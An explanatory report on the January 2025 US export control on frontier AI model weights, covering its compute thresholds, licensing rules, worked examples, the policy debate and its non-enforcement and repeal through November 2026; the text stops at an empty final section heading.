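# Export controls on the weights of closed frontier AI models

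## What does it mean to put an export control on an AI model's weights?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign people. States have long applied such controls to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses, such as machine tools, sensors and computers. In January 2025 the United States extended them to the weights of the most advanced AI models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model. The government never enforced that control and repealed it in November 2026. Before the repeal, in June 2026, it ordered one developer, Anthropic, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two named models, which restricted the use of the models as well as the movement of their weights.

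### Weights, access and chips

A large AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. The program converts a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the weights through many successive layers, and converts the result back into text. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes weights in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) as parameters that make the results of some operations count for more than others. To set the weights, the developer starts from arbitrary values, has the model predict the next word in a large amount of existing text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the weights hold most of what the model can do.

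That process is expensive. The usual measure of it is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. When it announced the control on weights in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running constantly at that speed would take nearly four months.

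Copying the weights costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in under half an hour. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and a thief can make it without removing the original.

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips to run them needs nothing further from the developer. They can run the model unobserved, train it further (for instance, to remove its refusals of dangerous requests), and pass it on to others. Most users of commercial models have only remote access. They send requests over the internet, usually through a programming interface called an API, and the developer's computers send back answers. Because the weights stay with the developer, it can log what a user asks, refuse a request, or close the account. It can do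 none of these things to someone running their own copy of the weights.

A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and sells this kind of access. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight.

Chips are separate from weights, but they can also be used remotely. A company in one country can rent chips in another and run whatever programs and weights it likes on them. BIS (2026) announced a new rule on this practice, with the stated aim of preventing anyone from getting around the existing limits on American chips by renting computing power in third countries.

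### How US export control works

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to GAO, the act lets the President regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy, and directs the President to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the rules under the act, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls arms exports under a separate set of rules.

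Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, the EAR cover every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world, apart from stated exclusions. An item in scope does not necessarily need a licence. BIS puts the items it singles out on the Commerce Control List. Everything else in scope is classed as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and BIS's *§ 738.2 Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains how to read it. The entry for model weights was ECCN 4E091. The 4 means computers, and the E means technology, as opposed to equipment (A) or software (D). The digits 091 fall in the range that BIS assigns to national-security controls. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, which an exporter normally looks up in the Commerce Country Chart, a grid of reasons against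 destinations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the list and chart together determine whether an item needs a licence for a given country.

"Export" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. Suppose a developer in California holds a controlled file of weights. Sending the file to a server in Germany by any means is an export. Sending it on from Germany to Brazil is a reexport, which still falls under American rules. If the German recipient gives the file to another company in Germany, or puts it to a new use, that is an in-country transfer.

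A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in the country. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents, or "protected individuals", a legal category that includes refugees. The definition also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. BIS classified weights as technology, so releasing them to a foreign person in the United States can be a deemed export.

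BIS does not count sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects the file, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. But handing over the decryption key requires the same kind of authorisation as handing over the file if the sender knows that an unlicensed release will follow.

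A licence is BIS's permission for exports described in an application. A licence exception lets exporters who meet its conditions go ahead without applying. The 2025 diffusion rule contained one for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. BIS often announces in advance how it will review licence applications. Under a presumption of approval, an applicant can expect a licence unless BIS finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant can expect a refusal unless it persuades BIS otherwise. Under case-by-case review, BIS declares no leaning. These review policies matter as much as the list of controlled items, and BIS can change them without changing the list. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case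 review.

The strictest controls usually apply to Country Group D:5. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* defines the group as the countries under a US arms embargo and takes its membership from the State Department, whose list prevails if the two differ. The group includes China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela. Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes, but Macau is outside the group, which is why many rules on chips refer to "D:5 or Macau".

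American jurisdiction also extends to some items made abroad. A foreign product can fall under the EAR if controlled US components make up more than a set share of its value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for the most heavily sanctioned destinations. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item can also be covered because its maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant derived from them, even if the item contains no American parts. BIS adapted this rule to AI by treating advanced computing equipment as the plant and the weights as its product. A model that a foreign company trained in its own country could then come under US control because of the chips used to train it, and so could a version that somebody later fine-tuned or compressed.

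BIS can impose a control without publishing a rule by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that the company needs a licence for specified exports. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) traces this power to a provision of ECRA on activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. It notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government keeps the letters private, and they often come before a public rule. The article also identifies ECRA as the most likely basis for the June 2026 order to Anthropic, but this was an inference because the government had not released the order's text.

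### Why published weights fall outside

These controls do not apply to open-weight models. BIS treats unclassified technology or software as "published", and so outside the EAR, once it has been made available to the public without restrictions on passing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough, so a developer can remove its weights from the controls by publishing them. A licence requirement would not keep the weights from a foreign buyer who can download the same file at home. The EAR also exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but the exemption lapses if they or their employer decide to keep the results proprietary.

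BIS wrote exceptions to the exclusion into the same section. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication, as do computer files ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame. BIS made no such exception for model weights. When it announced the 2025 rule, BIS confirmed that models with widely available weights were not subject to the new controls.

### What a state can confine, and to whom

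Deliberate non-diffusion is a government policy of keeping a capability within chosen countries or among chosen clients because the government does not want others to have it. Technologies also often spread slowly without anyone intending it, since a developer may hold a model back because it costs too much to run, or skip a country where it expects few customers. A government that restricts a capability can still share it generously with the countries and clients it has chosen. In the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said the rule was meant to "regulate the global diffusion" of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips, and the officials who announced it spoke as much about giving partners access as about excluding adversaries.

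A government can restrict a model's weights, its use, or the chips needed to train and run models. If it restricts only the weights, foreigners can still use the model through an API on the developer's terms. If it restricts use, as in June 2026, they lose that access too, even if the weights have never moved. Restricting chips affects every model, including those that foreign companies train themselves, but it does little to stop a customer abroad from paying to use a model that runs in Virginia. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), described the 2025 rule as aimed at both the models and the computing power to create them.

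According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule deleted the entry for weights and tightened the control on chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau.

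The government also has to decide who may have access, and the 2025 rule controlled access to chips both by country and by named client. Many countries had an allocation. BIS would presume approval until exports reached it and refuse applications after that. A data-centre operator could also apply for its own authorisation, which carried conditions on ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that an authorised operator would receive a separate allocation that no longer counted against the host country's, so two operators in the same country could face quite different limits.

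Control by country is simpler to administer, but it treats a hospital and a weapons laboratory in the same city alike. Control by client can distinguish between them, provided somebody vets each client and keeps checking who else gets access. "Country" may mean the item's destination, the location of the receiving company's headquarters, or the user's citizenship. The November 2026 rule is based on headquarters, so a Chinese firm that rents chips in Malaysia counts as Chinese. The June 2026 order was based on citizenship and covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

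### Chronology

GAO, Just Security and Morrison Foerster give the dates of the main events:

- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, with a new control on model weights.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the framework.
- 12 May 2026: GAO decides that the non-enforcement announcement is itself a rule, which the department must submit to Congress.
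- 12 June 2026: Anthropic disables access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a government order.
- 19 November 2026: BIS repeals most of the framework, including ECCN 4E091.

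## What did the January 2025 rule require?

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Most of the rule concerns chips. The part on weights consists of one new entry on the control list, a worldwide licence requirement, a policy for reviewing applications, one licence exception, an extension to weights trained abroad, and a warning to cloud companies. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply, but the Commerce Department gave up enforcement on 13 May.

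The published document contains BIS's explanation of the rule, followed by the regulations. The two disagree in several places, and only the regulations bind exporters.

### Counting to 10^26

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined parameters (also known as model weights) as any values that a model learns during training. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry was meant for the most advanced models. Exporters had to count the operations used to train a model but did not have to test what it could do. BIS considered this count a reasonable proxy for performance until somebody found a better measure.

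The count included every mathematical operation in pre-training (the first stage, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text) and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a smaller amount of training. It did not include operations used to collect and clean the training data.

BIS illustrated the method with a single network layer that connects each of I inputs to each of O outputs, and so has N = I × O weights. Passing one piece of data forward through the layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. The computer then works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error and how much error to pass to the previous layer. Each calculation takes another 2N operations. The total is 6N operations for one piece of data and 6ND for D pieces.

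For a language model the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. That gives a rule of thumb for the whole model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 10^12 parameters, all of them active, and 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

This model is just inside the entry. With 1.6 × 10^13 tokens it would have come to 9.6 × 10^25 and stayed outside.

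The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 10^12 parameters that uses a tenth of them per token would need 1.7 × 10^14 training tokens to reach the threshold, but its weights file would be as large as the first model's. An inspector who found either file could not tell from its size whether the entry covered it, and would need the developer's training records.

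Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older model has written. Without a special provision, a developer could have used a lot of compute to train one model, used its output to teach a much smaller one, and exported the smaller one freely. BIS addressed this in a technical note, which applied if more than ten per cent of the new model's training operations used unpublished data from a single older model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data to the new model's total. If the older model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it.

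Suppose a company trains a large closed-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then a small one with 2 × 10^25. Fifteen per cent of the small model's training uses unpublished text from the large one, and generating that text takes 10^24 operations. For the purposes of the entry, the small model's count is

(2 × 10^25) + (1 × 10^24) + (9 × 10^25) = 1.11 × 10^26

and BIS would have controlled it, even though it would not have controlled the large model. If the share had been nine per cent, the count would have been only 2 × 10^25. Where several unpublished models supplied the data, the developer added the training operations of the largest alone, and no operation counted twice.

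The note's wording did not limit it to a company's own models, so read literally, it also applied to a company that distilled a competitor's closed-weight model through an API. Such a company would rarely know how many operations the competitor had used.

### A threshold that rose with open-weight models

BIS saw no point in controlling closed-weight models weaker than the best open-weight model, because an adversary who can download the better model for free has no reason to steal a worse one. Note 2 to the entry therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model.

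To work out whether the entry covered its model, an exporter first identified the most advanced open-weight model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance). It then estimated the number of operations, F, needed to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. If the exporter's own model had been trained with fewer than F operations, the entry did not cover it. The threshold was in effect 10^26 operations or F, whichever was higher.

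In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the fixed threshold of 10^26 applied. If a company later published an open-weight model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold would rise to that number. A closed-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would become free to export, while one trained with 4 × 10^26 would stay under control. The threshold would be the same even if the company had wasted compute and used 10^27 operations to train its model.

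As training methods improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance normally falls. That would have lowered F and brought models that BIS had already released back under control. To give exporters certainty, BIS specified that F could only go up.

BIS's explanation and the regulation differ on what Note 2 compared. The explanation described the exempt models as those "less powerful" than the best open-weight model, as determined by the US AI Safety Institute (a government body that tested AI models) and the Department of Energy. Under the regulation, the exporter compared the amounts of compute used to train the models. A developer with unusually good secret methods could therefore have trained a model that beat every open-weight model with fewer than F operations, and the entry would not have covered it. This was a realistic possibility, since BIS itself believed that proprietary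 advances already gave closed-weight developers more capability from the same compute. An inefficient developer could also have used more than F operations to train a mediocre model, which would have remained under control.

Exporters could classify their own models if they relied on BIS's guidance or on a published opinion from the institute and the Energy Department. Otherwise they could ask BIS for a classification.

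Under Note 1, the entry did not cover a private model that a company made by further training an open-weight model, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of F, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) If F was below 10^26, a company could add 2 × 10^25 operations to an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 and export the private version without a licence. Adding 3 × 10^25 would exceed the allowance, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would put the model inside the entry. With F at 3 × 10^26, the allowance would have been 7.5 × 10^25.

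### Who needed a licence, and who could expect one

Exporters needed a licence to send weights covered by the entry to any country, including Canada and Britain. The requirement also applied to reexports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS gave regional stability as the main reason for control, and added an anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

BIS would review an application under a presumption of denial if the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the approved countries. The regulation contains no other presumption for weights, but the rule's explanation is inconsistent. One passage applies the presumption of denial to every application for weights, while a later one describes a presumption of approval for approved countries.

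The approved countries, besides the United States, were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose places whose governments had taken measures against diversion, the passing of controlled items to unauthorized people, and where firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the interests of the United States and its allies. The list included ten of the European Union's 27 members. Among the countries left out were Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece, Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland.

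Most companies from approved countries would not have had to apply for a licence, because BIS created an exception for them called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It was the only exception available for weights. The recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in an approved country, but the recipient itself could be located anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. It also had to store the weights in a facility that met BIS's standards for physical, network and personnel security, though companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet them.

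AIA also covered chips, but a chip recipient had to be located in an approved country as well as headquartered in one, and had to certify to the exporter what it would not do with the chips. BIS required no such certificate for weights. An American developer could therefore have sent its best model to a qualifying company abroad without filing anything with BIS in advance, as long as it kept records of the transfer.

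The exception for weights covers entities headquartered in an approved country "or" with an ultimate parent headquartered in one. Read literally, this would include a German subsidiary of a Chinese group, because the subsidiary is itself headquartered in Germany. But BIS's explanation excludes any entity whose ultimate parent is based outside the approved countries, and the ultimate parent's location also matters under the review policy for licences. An exporter that relied on the literal wording would have taken a considerable risk.

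The worldwide requirement would also have affected foreign staff inside American laboratories, because showing controlled weights to an Indian or Chinese engineer in San Francisco is a deemed export to India or China. BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of any nationality, a term already defined elsewhere in the EAR, if their employer or its ultimate parent was based in an approved country. A Chinese citizen on a laboratory's permanent staff could therefore work with the weights without a licence. The exemption did not cover visiting academics who fell outside the definition. BIS applied the same terms to deemed reexports, so a laboratory in London could also give its permanent Brazilian staff access.

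### Weights trained abroad

Without a foreign direct product rule, the entry would have applied mainly to American models, and a developer could have avoided it by training in another country. BIS wrote two provisions that together prevented this.

Most advanced AI chips depend on American technology or software somewhere in their design or manufacture, and BIS already claimed jurisdiction over such foreign-made chips when they were bound for certain groups of countries. The January 2025 rule began by extending that claim to chips bound for any country.

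BIS treated the chips, and the servers containing them, as major components of a plant. If such a plant outside the United States produced weights that met the definition in ECCN 4E091, those weights were subject to the EAR wherever they went next, even if no American company or citizen was involved in the training. Weights trained abroad entirely on chips outside American jurisdiction were not subject to the EAR. However, BIS judged that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and found that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology.

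The rule still covered a controlled model's weights after a company fine-tuned or quantized them, even if the company used uncontrolled chips to do so. Quantizing means storing each weight with fewer digits to make the model smaller.

Weights subject to the EAR did not automatically need a licence. The foreign developer could keep them where they were, and could use the same exception as an American exporter to send them to a qualifying recipient. The provision refers to the policy for reviewing chip licences, apparently by mistake, since BIS explained that the policy for weights applied.

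### Cloud companies, chips and remote use

A foreign company could also have its American subsidiary rent chips from a cloud provider in Virginia and train a model there. When training finished, the provider would transfer the weights to the subsidiary. This transfer would not be an export, because the provider and the subsidiary are both in the United States. The subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent overseas in minutes.

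BIS responded with a "red flag", a circumstance that should make a company ask questions before going ahead with a transaction. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) classes it as guidance. The red flag applied when a provider of computing services helped train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the approved countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, it had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that a provider might otherwise have aided and abetted a violation. The red flag did not prohibit the training itself, and a customer that kept its weights in the United States needed no licence for them.

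BIS also set chip quotas, because the control on weights would have achieved little if companies outside the approved countries could have bought enough chips to train equivalent models. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers they work on. A chip that performs 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second scores 16,000. Most countries that were neither approved nor under an arms embargo would each have a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,000 such chips. A data-centre operator with BIS's authorisation for one of these countries could install up to 633 million TPP there in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS set those limits about 12 months behind the clusters that it expected the most advanced models to need. Operators from approved countries could get a worldwide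 authorisation if they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in approved countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These quotas could not have stopped all training above the threshold of 10^26 operations, because a company that had all 49,000 of a country's chips could reach it in a little over three weeks at full speed.

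BIS therefore had reason to restrict what authorised operators did with their chips as well as how many they had. Without its permission, they could not train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 outside the approved countries, or rent chips for such training to a company based outside them. They could fine-tune a model of this kind if the extra training took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25. This limit was separate from the one in Note 1, which applied to versions of open-weight models and was calculated from F.

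The rule still allowed remote use of models. BIS wrote that it was controlling where weights and large clusters of chips were physically located, and placing no new restrictions on access through applications and APIs. Authorised operators could sell API access to models and rent out chips for running them. BIS promised not to prohibit this unless it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

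### Five transfers

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations, F is below that number, and BIS is fully enforcing the rule.

Suppose a developer wants to send the weights to a German carmaker for use in the carmaker's own data centre near Munich. The worldwide licence requirement applies, but the carmaker qualifies for licence exception AIA because it has its headquarters in an approved country. If the data centre meets the security standards, the developer can send the weights without applying for a licence. If a company from outside the approved countries bought the carmaker and became its ultimate parent, BIS would expect a licence application for any further transfer and would presume that it should refuse.

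**An American cloud company's data centre in Poland.** Poland is not an approved country, but AIA depends on where the recipient has its headquarters. Because the cloud company is American and Poland is not under an arms embargo, the developer again needs no licence, subject to the same security standards. The company can run the model there for its customers. If it operates there under BIS's authorisation, it can also fine-tune the model within the limit of 5 × 10^25 operations, but it needs permission to train a new model of this size there.

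**A Polish firm in Poland.** If the recipient is instead a Polish software company with a data centre next door, the developer cannot use AIA and must apply for a licence under a presumption of denial. Using servers in Berlin would not change this, because the company would still be headquartered in Poland. Copying the weights from the American company's data centre would require the same licence, because it would be a transfer within Poland.

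**Weights trained in Malaysia by a Singaporean firm.** A Singaporean company trains its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations in a Malaysian data centre, using chips subject to the EAR. If the data centre belonged to an authorised operator, the company would have needed BIS's permission before training began. In this example, the company instead owns the chips and bought them before the rule. Its weights fall under the EAR because they are the foreign product of a controlled plant. The company can leave them in Malaysia and sell access to the model. Sending them home to Singapore is a reexport that needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse under a presumption of denial because the end user is based outside the approved countries. The company could send the weights to the German carmaker under AIA without a licence. It could also publish them and then take them anywhere.

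**A Polish customer using the model remotely.** The Polish software company buys API access instead of obtaining the weights. It sends requests and receives answers, but the weights stay where they are, so nobody needs a licence under the rule. This is true whether the servers are in Virginia or in the American company's data centre in Poland. The customer could also pay the provider to fine-tune the model on the customer's documents, but the provider would have to keep the resulting weights because the fine-tuned model would still be above the threshold.

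## Why was the rule made, and why was it withdrawn?

The Biden administration published the rule in its last week in office and gave two main reasons for it. The first was the risk of misuse. In the rule's preamble, BIS cited a 2024 intelligence assessment that AI models could support military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. For example, BIS said a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give an untrained person protocols for making a weapon and help with troubleshooting. The second reason was American leadership in AI. When BIS announced the rule, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said it would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

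These reasons call for different controls. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs only access to the model, and the rule did not restrict remote access. A control on weights can therefore reduce misuse only by keeping the model with a company that can monitor its users and refuse their requests. Leadership in AI depends more on who has the chips to train the next model.

### Gaps in the chip controls

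Analysts who defended the rule talked mostly about enforcement. The United States had restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers were moving chips through third countries, and Chinese companies could legally rent chips in other companies' data centres. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion from January 2025, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and Patel believed that much of it was for Chinese companies. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, cited reports that after Nvidia inspected a data centre to check that its chips were there, the operators packed them up and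 shipped them out.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, explained in the same discussion why weights belonged in a rule about chips. American cloud companies want to run models close to their customers, so they need to store weights on servers in places like Saudi Arabia. A thief who copies those weights no longer needs the chips to train such a model. Without protection for weights, a country could obey every chip limit and still get the model those limits were meant to keep from it. Heim called the rule's explicit security requirements for storing weights unprecedented.

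Defenders also liked that BIS had published its terms, so a company could read in advance what BIS would ask of it. Two days after the announcement, Frazier, Heim and colleagues (2025) discussed in *Lawfare Daily* how Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had previously needed a licence for each shipment of advanced chips to the Emirates. The government could attach conditions to those licences that nobody else knew about. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, considered the new openness a large change, since governments usually make national-security decisions in private.

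### Objections to the chip quotas

Most of the public argument was about the quotas. Shortly before the announcement, Matthew Eitel, chief of staff at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), wrote that industry groups were privately telling officials that the controls would hit everyday uses of AI and affect more than a quarter of global demand for data centres. The groups also objected to the government's declaration that the rule was not a "significant regulatory action", which let it skip the usual review by outside parties.

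The rule threatened some companies more than others. Patel expected Nvidia to suffer because the West had too few data centres to take the chips that the rule would stop it from selling elsewhere. Oracle, which sells the chips as part of its own systems, was in a similar position. The largest cloud companies could do well, since a single authorisation would let them build in most of the world while smaller competitors applied country by country. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company was confident it could comply.

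Goodrich advised watching what companies told their shareholders. In earlier rounds of export controls, some had publicly predicted catastrophe and then reported no effect on their business. Heim suspected that timing explained some of the outcry, because companies had little reason to attack the October 2022 controls when the officials who wrote them had two more years in office, whereas in January 2025 a new administration was days away. These are fair reasons to discount the most extreme predictions, but neither man estimated the lost sales, and Patel's point about the shortage of data centres went largely unanswered.

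Governments objected to being ranked. Eitel listed India, Singapore, Vietnam and Mexico among the partners left outside the top group, along with many members of NATO and the European Union. He expected the rule to strengthen European calls for "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American technology, and thought the EU might use an untested law against economic coercion. The European Commission complained that the rule split its single market.

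Heim and Egan disagreed about how much this mattered. In the discussion by Frazier and colleagues, Heim argued that nothing would change for most of the world, because hardly anyone outside the top group had planned a cluster of a hundred thousand chips. Egan agreed about the practical effect, and added that a buyer in most countries could still get about 1,700 of the most advanced chips a year without a licence. But she thought the insult did real damage. She said that countries that control a supply chain do tell others what they may have, but normally in private.

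Critics also warned that if American companies could not sell freely, Chinese ones would take their place. Senator Ted Cruz predicted that the rule might end American dominance in AI. In reply, Heim cited a database of about 800 AI models kept by the research organisation Epoch. Of the 250 or so whose hardware was known, he found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Goodrich told ChinaTalk that nobody had found a large data centre outside China running on Chinese AI chips, and that Chinese factories could not yet meet demand at home. Egan expected buyers to stay with American chips even if they resented it. She compared this to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had talked for eight or nine years about depending less on China and had achieved little.

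This was a good answer for January 2025, and Heim claimed no more than that. He thought the rule was most likely to fail if officials assumed that China's chip shortage would last, and he wanted someone to check the evidence every six months or every year.

Egan's own worry was enforcement. BIS was already short of money and struggling with its existing work, and the rule required it to supervise exports to most of the world. The rule's defenders in the two discussions had no real answer beyond the hope that a few large authorisations would take less work than a licence for every shipment.

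### Objections to the control on weights

Few of these complaints concerned the weights. Heim described that part of the rule as aimed at future models, and said that no model in the public domain had yet crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. American and allied companies could also use a broad licence exception. Most AI developers could expect little change, while chip companies stood to lose sales within months.

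Some objections to the quotas nevertheless applied more strongly to the controls on weights. A Polish company could buy chips until Poland's allocation ran out, but BIS would apply a presumption of denial to even the first application to export weights to it, however secure its data centre. Heim himself thought the list of approved countries was too rigid and wanted BIS to publish conditions for joining it.

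Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out that countries outside the approved group could still use American models and rent American chips, but the United States would be able to cut off their access. They might also miss out on the technical skill that comes from running their own machines. He cited an argument that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its models so cheaply partly because it grew out of a hedge fund that had run its own servers for 15 years. Heim did not dispute that the United States could cut off access, and compared the arrangement to the banking system, where it has the same power. Defenders of the rule saw this power as part of its value, but it would give a government reason to look elsewhere when choosing where to run the computer systems for its hospitals or tax offices.

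Heim also pointed out that the rule did not protect weights that stayed in the United States, where developers trained and ran most of the leading models. BIS could require a data centre near Munich to meet its security standards before receiving weights, but had no equivalent power over the data centre in Virginia that sent them. Thieves usually take digital files by hacking, which they can do from anywhere. Heim saw this as a reason to add security rules at home. One could equally conclude that an export rule was the wrong tool, since it put the strictest conditions on the copies abroad, which were the fewest.

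China's own progress also limited what the control could achieve. According to figures Egan had seen, DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released the month before, on about 2,000 Nvidia chips for around six million dollars. She did not expect the rule to make much difference to China's efforts to catch up, which already included heavy state investment and covert activity. She thought the security requirements mattered more because they made theft harder.

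### The announcement of May 2025

The Trump administration stopped the rule two days before companies had to comply with it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues, as critics had since January, that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The announcement does not mention model weights. BIS promised a replacement, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told staff not to enforce the old rule.

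Kessler also said that the administration would share American AI with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries, which is close to what Biden's officials had said. The law firm WilmerHale noted this continuity in *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). On the same day, BIS issued guidance on diversion, on the use of American chips to train models for Chinese companies, and on Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS held that Huawei had obtained the Ascend chips in breach of American export controls, and that anyone who bought or used them therefore risked a violation too. The administration thus shared the critics' fear of Chinese competition, and tried to counter it by making the competing chips legally risky to buy or use. WilmerHale left open whether controls on closed weights would return.

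The Commerce Department began the process of rescinding the rule in May 2025. Many accounts give that month as the date of the repeal, and the title of the department's announcement contains the word "rescission", but an announcement alone cannot repeal a regulation. GAO later compared the two published versions of the announcement. On the web page, dated 13 May, the department "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF, dated 12 May, it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO in January 2026 that "initiated" was correct and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete.

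Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to Congress before the rule can take effect, and Congress can then overturn it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department's announcement that it planned to rescind the export rule and would not enforce it counted as a rule under the Act. The department argued that it had only described how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but decided that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule because it suspended the licensing requirements for everyone. As evidence, GAO quoted the department's statement that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

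After the decision, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the 2025 rule. BIS had still not sent the announcement to Congress, and the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A developer that had sent controlled weights to a Polish customer without a licence in late 2025 could cite the press release in its defence, but the regulation was still in force. The risk of enforcement was probably small under this administration, but a later one might have taken a different view.

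BIS came close to changing the 2025 framework earlier. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that the White House budget office had received a final rule from BIS on 26 February. According to the government's published agenda, the rule would rescind "portions" of the framework and create a more streamlined one for deploying American AI abroad. BIS withdrew the rule about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026), so the 2025 text stayed in place for another eight months.

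### What the November 2026 rule removed, kept and added

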